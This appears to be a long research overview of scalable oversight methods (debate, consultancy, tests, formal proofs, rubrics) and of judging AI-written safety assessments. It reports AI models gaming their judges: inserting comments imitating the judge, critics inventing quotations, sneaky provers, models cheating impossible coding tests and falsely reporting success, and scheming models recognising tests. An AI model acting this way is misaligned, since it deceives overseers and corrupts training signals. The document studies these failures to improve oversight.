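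The researchers found no rule that stopped another tactic, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a fatal mistake, without knowing where it is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, perhaps from a different line of reasoning, but can't find the mistake either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, but the honest debater can't tell which and can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the bad one. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are fine. A sound argument of 1,000 steps would look almost the same to the judge, who would see 20 good steps and an opponent insisting that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge will therefore accept false conclusions or reject true ones, depending on whether they trust such arguments.

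Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number that isn't prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater trying to show that it has no prime factors can claim that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater can't always say which without being able to factor the number. Splitting the ranges further rarely helps, because almost every small range contains no factor. The honest debater might still win in this case by explaining that factoring is hard, so nobody should expect an opponent to find the flaw. For the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano found no such way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

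They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if a random search would probably expose its flaws. That could be the case because the argument is short enough, or because its conclusion would survive a few mistakes. Many expert opinions don't meet this standard. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident that an experiment is sound but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check step by step.

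### Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since proposed two protocols that require less of the honest debater. One, from 2023, is doubly-efficient debate. In its simplest form, one debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The researchers prove that the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing and can win with a feasible amount, even against an opponent with vastly more.

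This assumes that someone can write out the reasoning in a manageable number of steps that a person can check. In complexity theory, a feasible number of steps can be any fixed power of the problem's size n, even n¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰ when n is 2. An AI system might also reach an answer quickly through learned intuitions that would take far too many steps to write out. The debaters would then have to split the argument and explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

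Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, addresses this by no longer requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is wrong and neither side knows which. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks a step at random and insists it is true, it will be right 99 times in 100, just as the estimator predicted, so it gains nothing.

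The proof shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. A proof with 100 essential steps isn't stable. If the estimator can't tell that the proof is sound and gives each step an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 37%, and the judge has no reason to accept a true conclusion. A conclusion with several independent lines of evidence is more stable. We can't tell from the theory how many of the arguments that matter for AI safety are stable.

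### Consultancy, the method debate has to beat

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a baseline in which one AI model defends an answer and a less capable judge can question it before deciding. In many experiments, researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would then be right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly on 75% of questions, the same judge would be right 75% of the time. Debate that gets judges to 70% accuracy would therefore beat assigned consultancy but lose to open consultancy.

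The early results also depended on what the judge could see. In experiments from 2023 and 2024 by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Debate helped the judges, and Khan's team found that debaters optimised to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges believed the consultants more often. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate in mathematics, coding and logic. Their judges were weaker AI models that could see the whole problem, and debate helped them less or not at all.

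Some of the gain in the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't otherwise read. Such quoting would help a judge who has no time to read everything, as with a year of experiment logs. The gain is weaker evidence that debate would help a judge who has the whole plan on one page and doesn't understand it.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy when the judge could see everything. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In debate, the stronger model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the solution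 before both sides gave their arguments.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages F1 for correct solutions and F1 for wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything when 70% of solutions are correct gets only 0.41. The table gives the gain from debate in hundredths, and wrong solutions accepted as a share of all verdicts:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Wrong and accepted, consultancy | Wrong and accepted, debate |
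|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. For the other two pairs, the data rule out gains larger than roughly three to five points, but not smaller ones.

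The gain in the first row depends partly on the judge and its instructions. It fell to 7.3 points under simpler instructions, because the judge did better with consultancy, and to 3.3 points when Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge. The score with debate hardly changed in either case, so the critic was mainly making up for the judge's weakness. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap to debate.

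Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening verdict. For the three successful pairs, in 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only this opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate. With the Claude models, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and the opening-only version about $0.76.

Elasky and colleagues found that, for the method to succeed, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In one successful case, the judge had approved a program after trying little more than the sample inputs. The critic then pointed out that the program allowed some impossible inputs, and the judge wrote a new test that confirmed this.

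In one failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program went wrong when n was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. When gpt-oss judges were right, they had done their own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. An AI model rated this checking and no person reviewed its ratings, but the drop is large.

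Five pairs are too few to establish these conditions. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and the logic puzzles appeared only among the successes. Ranking the five pairs by an irrelevant property would put the three successes on top one time in ten by chance. The test with the stronger judge supports the first condition, since the gain shrank when the gap between critic and judge narrowed, but it involved only one pair.

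The judges in the successful pairs also scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. A lab could therefore have skipped the judge, used the critic's verdict as the label and done about as well. But the lab couldn't rely on that verdict once training rewarded the critic for winning.

### What happens when debate is part of training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its answers. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to give rewards.

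Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers set the reward. Debate raised the peak by only about two points, but the model stayed near it. This matters for fuzzy tasks, where a lab can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

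Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. When they made the judge much weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, although Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from later speeches when they tested debate without training.

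Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparing solutions side by side therefore does not protect against over-optimisation. In these experiments, a correct answer existed and the judge could sometimes derive it. Debate may work less well where neither is true.

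### Experiments with human judges

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that compared simple aids with open consultancy. In both, people knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were correct on 75% of the questions. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to an AI model. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who always accepted the AI's first answer would have scored 75%. The opposing arguments did make people more accurate on questions the AI got wrong, probably because they made people less inclined to follow the AI.

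In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of related questions to look up, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Ten people who did the research without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 others. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists would help a non-expert, so better guidance might have worked.

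After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the cause, meaning the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. A long wrong answer contains many true statements, and each one a person confirms can make the conclusion look better. Paying people $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

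Bowman and colleagues' participants had early success, doing better with a model than they or the model did alone. But on the specialist questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that participants may have answered what they already knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy will work less often as models' knowledge comes to cover everything their judges know.

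*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and consultant. About half the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

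The percentages imply a debate group of 92 people, which gives the final score a margin of error of about ten points. The debates clearly changed some wrong beliefs, but the final score of 57.6% could still be chance, since people who gave up their false beliefs and guessed would average 50%. The researchers also told the consultant which side to take, so the result doesn't show that debate beats open consultancy. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

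### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees, using ratings like those in chess. They tested four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but that the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. These rates were for nested oversight, where each model helps oversee a stronger one, so errors can build up across steps, as they do when people split a question into parts.

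In the debate game, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters didn't make judges do worse. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. A lab would use stronger debaters on harder questions, and this test didn't cover that combination.

Very weak judges may do better with a less combative format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. Two models with the same blind spot may also agree on a wrong answer, and nobody will then have a reason to question it.

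### Checks to run before relying on debate

A lab should first measure how often the judge alone, the critic alone, and the judge with the critic are right on a few hundred solutions whose correctness it already knows. If the judge is right 65% of the time alone and 66% with the critic, while the critic alone is right 80% of the time, the critic's answers contain useful information that the judge isn't using, and more rounds of debate probably won't help. If the critic alone is also right 65% of the time, the lab needs a better critic. The lab should also test open consultancy and record how often a judge who always accepted the AI's answer would be right.

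The lab should separate the results for right and wrong solutions. If a debate format makes judges more suspicious, they will reject more wrong solutions but also more right ones, and overall accuracy can hide both changes. Separating the results is especially important when the AI is usually right, because the test will contain few wrong solutions. If the AI is right on 95% of 200 solutions, only ten are wrong, so the lab should add more wrong ones.

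The lab can put invented objections into some of the debates to find out whether judges check what they read. A judge who accepts most of them is trusting the critic without checking. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to name the strongest test that would distinguish the two sides' accounts. For Plans A and B, the test would be to look at what the model can see when it opens the project folder. If the judge can't name such a test, an expert should look at the pair.

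Long arguments need a separate test, in which the lab plants a single mistake in otherwise sound arguments and counts how often the critic finds it. Suppose half of all long arguments have a mistake. If the critic finds 95% of mistakes and never raises a false alarm, an argument in which it finds nothing has about a 5% chance of being wrong. If it finds only 20%, the chance is still 44%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Mistakes in real obfuscated arguments may be harder to find than planted ones, since the author doesn't know where they are either.

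As with any AI judge, the lab has to keep running these tests during training, using known solutions kept out of the training data. It should also limit the length of critiques and have someone read transcripts from late in training. A person can easily spot invented quotations and comments written as if by the judge, which may not show in the win rates. If the judge's accuracy on the known solutions falls while the solver's reward rises, the lab should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the model.

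## Replacing opinion with tests, proofs and written criteria

In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the judge changed its assessment of a program after writing and running a new test. A lab can build in checks like this from the start, so that the verdict depends less on opinion. It can run both solutions, ask for a proof that a computer can check, agree on written criteria, or train the AI to write solutions that people can follow, though each of these still leaves the judge something to decide.

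### Running both solutions

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose two programs check whether a year is a leap year. Program A returns yes for every year divisible by 4. Program B does the same, except that it returns no for years divisible by 100 but not by 400. Both pass a developer's tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but only B gives the right answer for 2100, which is not a leap year.

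The programs disagree about three years in every 400. A test on 100 random years would miss the difference 47% of the time, while a test on 1,000 would almost certainly reveal it. In general, if two programs agree on n random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3/n of inputs chosen the same way. This helps little if the bug appears on only one special input, or if both programs contain the same mistake.

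Code can also pass every test and still be bad. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check whether each fix works. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from three projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

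The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate for AI fixes that passed the tests was about half. The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI fixes as often as good human ones. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these. Others were badly written, which the tests weren't meant to detect.

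The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt each with no feedback, so current agents may do better. The maintainers' opinions aren't fully reliable, since they turned down almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted. The tests were more reliable when they rejected a fix than when they passed one. Maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found a good fix for only one problem. If one of two programs fails a sound test and the other passes, the judge can usually choose the one that passes, but if both pass, someone still has to read them.

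Running both experiment plans is less informative. If Plan A finds no scheming and Plan B finds some, the judge still doesn't know which result to believe. The lab could first train a model to scheme and see which plan catches it. This would show which plan works on that model, but the judge would still have to decide whether a model that learned to scheme by itself would behave the same way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

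A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. In the programming language Lean, people write both a theorem and its proof as code. One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement is that if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof supplies k = m + n and the rules of arithmetic that turn 2m + 2n into 2(m + n). The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the correspondence between mathematics and programming that makes this possible. A statement corresponds to a type of data, and a proof corresponds to a program that produces something of that type.

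A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved, whether or not a person could read the whole proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

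Proof checkers can have bugs, though. According to the Collatz conjecture, you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that some number never reaches 1, without naming the number. Kumar then found that the same trick made Lean accept a plainly false statement, because its kernel had skipped a check. Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the bug report, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026).

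A more common worry is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good case to consider. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is at most

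2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large n this is less than 2^(cn), however small c is. A Lean version of the proof was ready a day after the model found the refutation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026).

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but Lean did not check the paper's exact bound.

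A small change in wording can make a formal statement worthless. Suppose someone means to prove that one algorithm solves 3-SAT quickly for every n, but instead writes that for every n, some algorithm solves 3-SAT quickly. The second statement is trivially true because there are only finitely many lists of conditions for each n, so a program could store all the answers in a table. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would refute nothing. To catch the mistake, a person has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the proof.

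People don't always do this. OpenAI's release that month contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically for this release.

Even when the formal statement is right, the check covers the theorem and not necessarily the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written one. The mismatch doesn't make the theorem doubtful, since the Lean proof can be right even if the written one contains a mistake, but it matters to a judge comparing two written proofs. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. Like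 Turing's result, this rules out a procedure that works for every text, but mathematicians can still check what a particular statement means.

Lean also can't show which of two valid proofs is more useful. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted their own proofs that the hypothesis is false, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Fortnow suggests starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). A researcher who wants the fastest algorithm might prefer OpenAI's proof, while a teacher would probably choose one of the others.

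Even the best bound may have little practical value. If the constant hidden by the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the bound for a million variables is about 2^(0.97n), hardly better than trying every combination. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. The proof is still valid, but a judge would need to know these limits to decide how much the result is worth.

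### Scoring solutions against written criteria

Nobody can run or formally prove a strategy report. A lab can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge rates how well the solution meets each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the solution's score is the weighted average

S = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and vₖ is the rating. Suppose a rubric for experiment plans gives the number of test situations a weight of 3 and the statistics a weight of 2. Plan A gets 0.9 on both, and Plan B gets 0.4 and 0.5. A third criterion is whether the plan hides the test from the model, on which Plan A gets 0.1 and Plan B gets 0.9. The winner depends on the weight of this third criterion:

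| Weight on hiding the test | Plan A's score | Plan B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody thought of it) | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Each rating is easier to make than an overall verdict, and other people can see where the score came from. But Plan B wins only if the third weight is above about 2.9, so whoever sets the weights is in effect choosing the plan. When a single flaw can ruin an experiment, it is better to reject any plan that has it before scoring anything else.

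Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to write a new rubric for each research question. They collected 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, and at least three of their 16 experts chose the better report in each pair. The model wrote a rubric, another model scored both reports with it, and the first model earned a reward if the report that most experts preferred got the higher score. They then tested several methods on pairs they had held back:

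| How the better report was chosen | Match with the experts' majority |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, choosing directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5, writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, writing a rubric for each question, before training | 58.5% |
| The same model after training | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. GPT-5 gained less than one point by writing a rubric first, which could easily be luck, since each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Learning from the experts' choices seems to have helped much more than writing the criteria down.

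Two experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs, and the rubric agreed with the majority of experts on 65.7%. The limit for a model trained on these labels could be much higher than 71.4%, because a majority vote is less noisy than a single expert's vote. Lv and colleagues nevertheless treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound and conclude that the rubric closes most of the gap.

Suppose that on every pair, 83% of experts would prefer the same report. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, but a judge who always picked the more popular report would match a majority of three 92% of the time. Alternatively, suppose all experts agree on 43% of pairs and are evenly split on the other 57%. Two experts would again agree about 71% of the time, but no judge could match the majority on more than about 71% of pairs. With three votes per pair, the overall agreement rates can't distinguish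 these cases. Asking ten experts about a few hundred of the pairs would give a much better idea of how often a judge could match the majority.

Either way, this is a limit on predicting which report experts prefer, and they may prefer the wrong one. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, but had no answer key showing which of the remaining two was better. Some of the disagreement is probably also a matter of taste, since experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

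Lv and colleagues also used the rubrics to train an AI system that writes reports. Its score on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3 with the learned rubrics, and to 43.4 with rubrics written by GPT-5. These scores also came from AI judges, so it would be worth having experts compare reports from before and after training. A system can over-optimise a rubric, as it can any proxy, for example by adding a section with little substance for each criterion.

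### Solutions that people can follow

A lab can also train an AI to write solutions that are easier to check. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game on school-level maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers repeated this over several rounds so that the verifier kept learning from the latest misleading solutions.

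As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions judged the helpful ones more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The game makes an honest model easier to check, but it also produces a model that is better at fooling people. Training only for correct answers made the model's solutions harder for people to check, but it made the model better at maths than the game did. The researchers called this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

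The verifier also had to learn from problems with known answers, which are scarce for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Kenton and colleagues' debate training in 2026 also set one role against another, but didn't use the correct answers to give rewards. Letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution for readers might reduce the legibility tax. The judge would then need to check that the rewritten version describes the same solution.

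STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something similar with human authors. Each paper submitted for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains it. The organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more, up from about 800. They also limited each author to five papers and made submissions public.

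Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the speaker. Authors may use AI to make the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the organisers' statement that the paper is still the main thing being evaluated. A clear talk is good evidence that the author understands the proof, but a wrong proof can also sound clear, and a reviewer can't interrupt a recording to ask about a suspicious step.

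### When nobody can check the whole solution

Tests, proofs and rubrics require someone who knows what to ask for. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare AI models in a future where people can't tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed, and can't reliably write hard enough questions, confirm the right answers or assess a long answer as a whole. The method still assumes that a person can confirm an error in a wrong answer by looking at a small part of it, such as a step that has a counterexample.

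One model writes a question and its own answer, and the other models look for flaws in both. If they find a real flaw, the question is dropped. Otherwise, another model answers it, and the first model either accepts the answer or names a specific error. The two can debate the alleged error for up to five turns each, and then a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds.

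Marro and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the results into ratings. The chance that an answer survives depends on the strength of the model that wrote it minus the difficulty of the question, so nobody has to label the difficulty in advance.

They tried this on eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. After removing flawed questions, they had 1,897 attempted answers. The ratings correctly predicted 92% of results on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result. The ratings also matched the models' ranking on three maths competitions fairly well, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and the four strongest had similar ratings, so much of this match may come from the difference between old and new models.

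People had to settle only 61 disputes in the main experiment. The ranking hardly changed when weaker models, even GPT-3.5, made the decisions instead. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could oversee stronger models in the same way, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The panels unanimously upheld 566 objections to answers and rejected only 10, so a judge who upheld every objection without reading it would have produced nearly the same ranking.

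An answer can also survive because the critic missed the error. In about two thirds of cases where a model gave an answer, the question's author accepted it. When Marro and colleagues compared surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% of pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Between the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. That is encouraging, but it doesn't count cases where both models made the same mistake.

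They also explain why tools and formal proofs aren't enough by themselves. A person who uses a tool has to operate it correctly, interpret its output and trust whoever built it, all of which get harder as solutions grow. They object to formal proof because many tasks have no formal version, the formal statement may be wrong, and writing the proof takes a lot of human work. They argue that if an AI writes the proof and it is too long to read, people again have to trust the AI.

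The objection about human work is out of date. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that people no longer need to write Lean code, and that Anthropic had just formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem. The objection about trust also leaves out Lean's kernel, which checks the proof no matter who wrote it. The other two objections still hold, and the first of them is decisive for most research plans, because nobody can state as a theorem that an experiment would catch a scheming model.

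Marro and colleagues' method would help with only some of the flaws in such plans. A judge could easily confirm a complaint about Plan A's file name. But if a critic says Plan B's 60 situations are too few, or too unlike real use, there may be no small part of the plan that proves the critic right or wrong.

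## Judging AI-written alignment research

A lab that picks the worse of two experiment plans can often recover, because someone may notice odd results and run the other plan. Picking the worse of two safety assessments is more dangerous. Suppose a lab wants to release a model, and AI agents write two assessments of it based on the same ten studies, none of which found scheming. In Assessment X, the agents treat the studies as independent and put the chance that the model schemes below 0.01%. In Assessment Y, they suspect that the studies share a flaw and put the chance at 2%. The lab was hoping for X, but if X is wrong, the lab may find out only after releasing a model that schemes.

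Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that labs could make this mistake even if none of the AI agents doing the research is scheming. They consider a plan in which agents that people believe to be safe gather evidence about the next generation of agents. If that generation passes, it studies the one after it. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the risk that the research looks convincing but is unintentionally wrong. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, but they set those possibilities aside.

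### Two judgements behind every safety assessment

One difficulty is that the lab can't safely give the new model a real opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. Researchers therefore measure stand-ins, such as answers on honesty tests, signals inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a stand-in reveals about the new model. Research on making models more capable has less of this problem, because a benchmark usually measures something close to what the developer wants.

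The other hard task is combining evidence that may share flaws. Suppose three studies find no scheming, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading, meaning it would find nothing even if the model schemed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose the same AI agent set up all three and called each test file something like scheming_test.py. If that is the only flaw, either all three mislead or none do, so the chance is 10%.

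To see what this does to a safety assessment, suppose the lab thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that the model schemes, and that a model that doesn't scheme always passes:

| Source of each study's 10% risk | Chance that all three mislead | Chance of scheming after three good results | Chance of scheming after ten good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 0.1% | 0.025% | Practically zero |
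| Half from one shared flaw | 5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Entirely from one shared flaw | 10% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Seven more studies help a lot in the first row and not at all in the other two. Assessment X is right if the studies' flaws are separate, and Assessment Y is about right if they are shared. Checking the studies one at a time won't show whether the flaws are shared, because each study's 10% uncertainty could be correct either way.

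Some shared flaws are easy to find, as when two studies use the same technique, but others don't show up even when someone compares every pair of studies. If you flip two coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, yet any two of them determine the third. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time. A lab could simplify the problem by having an AI agent pick a few key studies, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

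### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

People also make mistakes in both tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to find. One is optimisation pressure, which tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. Another is that some mistakes will be unlike human ones. The file name is one example. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from clues no reviewer would think to check. Future arguments may also rest on concepts that people can't follow.

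The other two reasons are about combining studies. AI agents that share weights and training data will probably share more mistakes than separate human research groups would. They can also produce far more research, which leaves reviewers less time for each study and creates more hidden connections between studies.

There is good evidence that AI models make similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By Kohli's formula, the three models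 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The evidence for the other reasons is more mixed. The experiments in which people accepted more wrong programs after training support the worry about approval, but nobody has shown how large the effect is for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues also point to misbehaviour on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Researchers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, which they usually won't know about an open research question.

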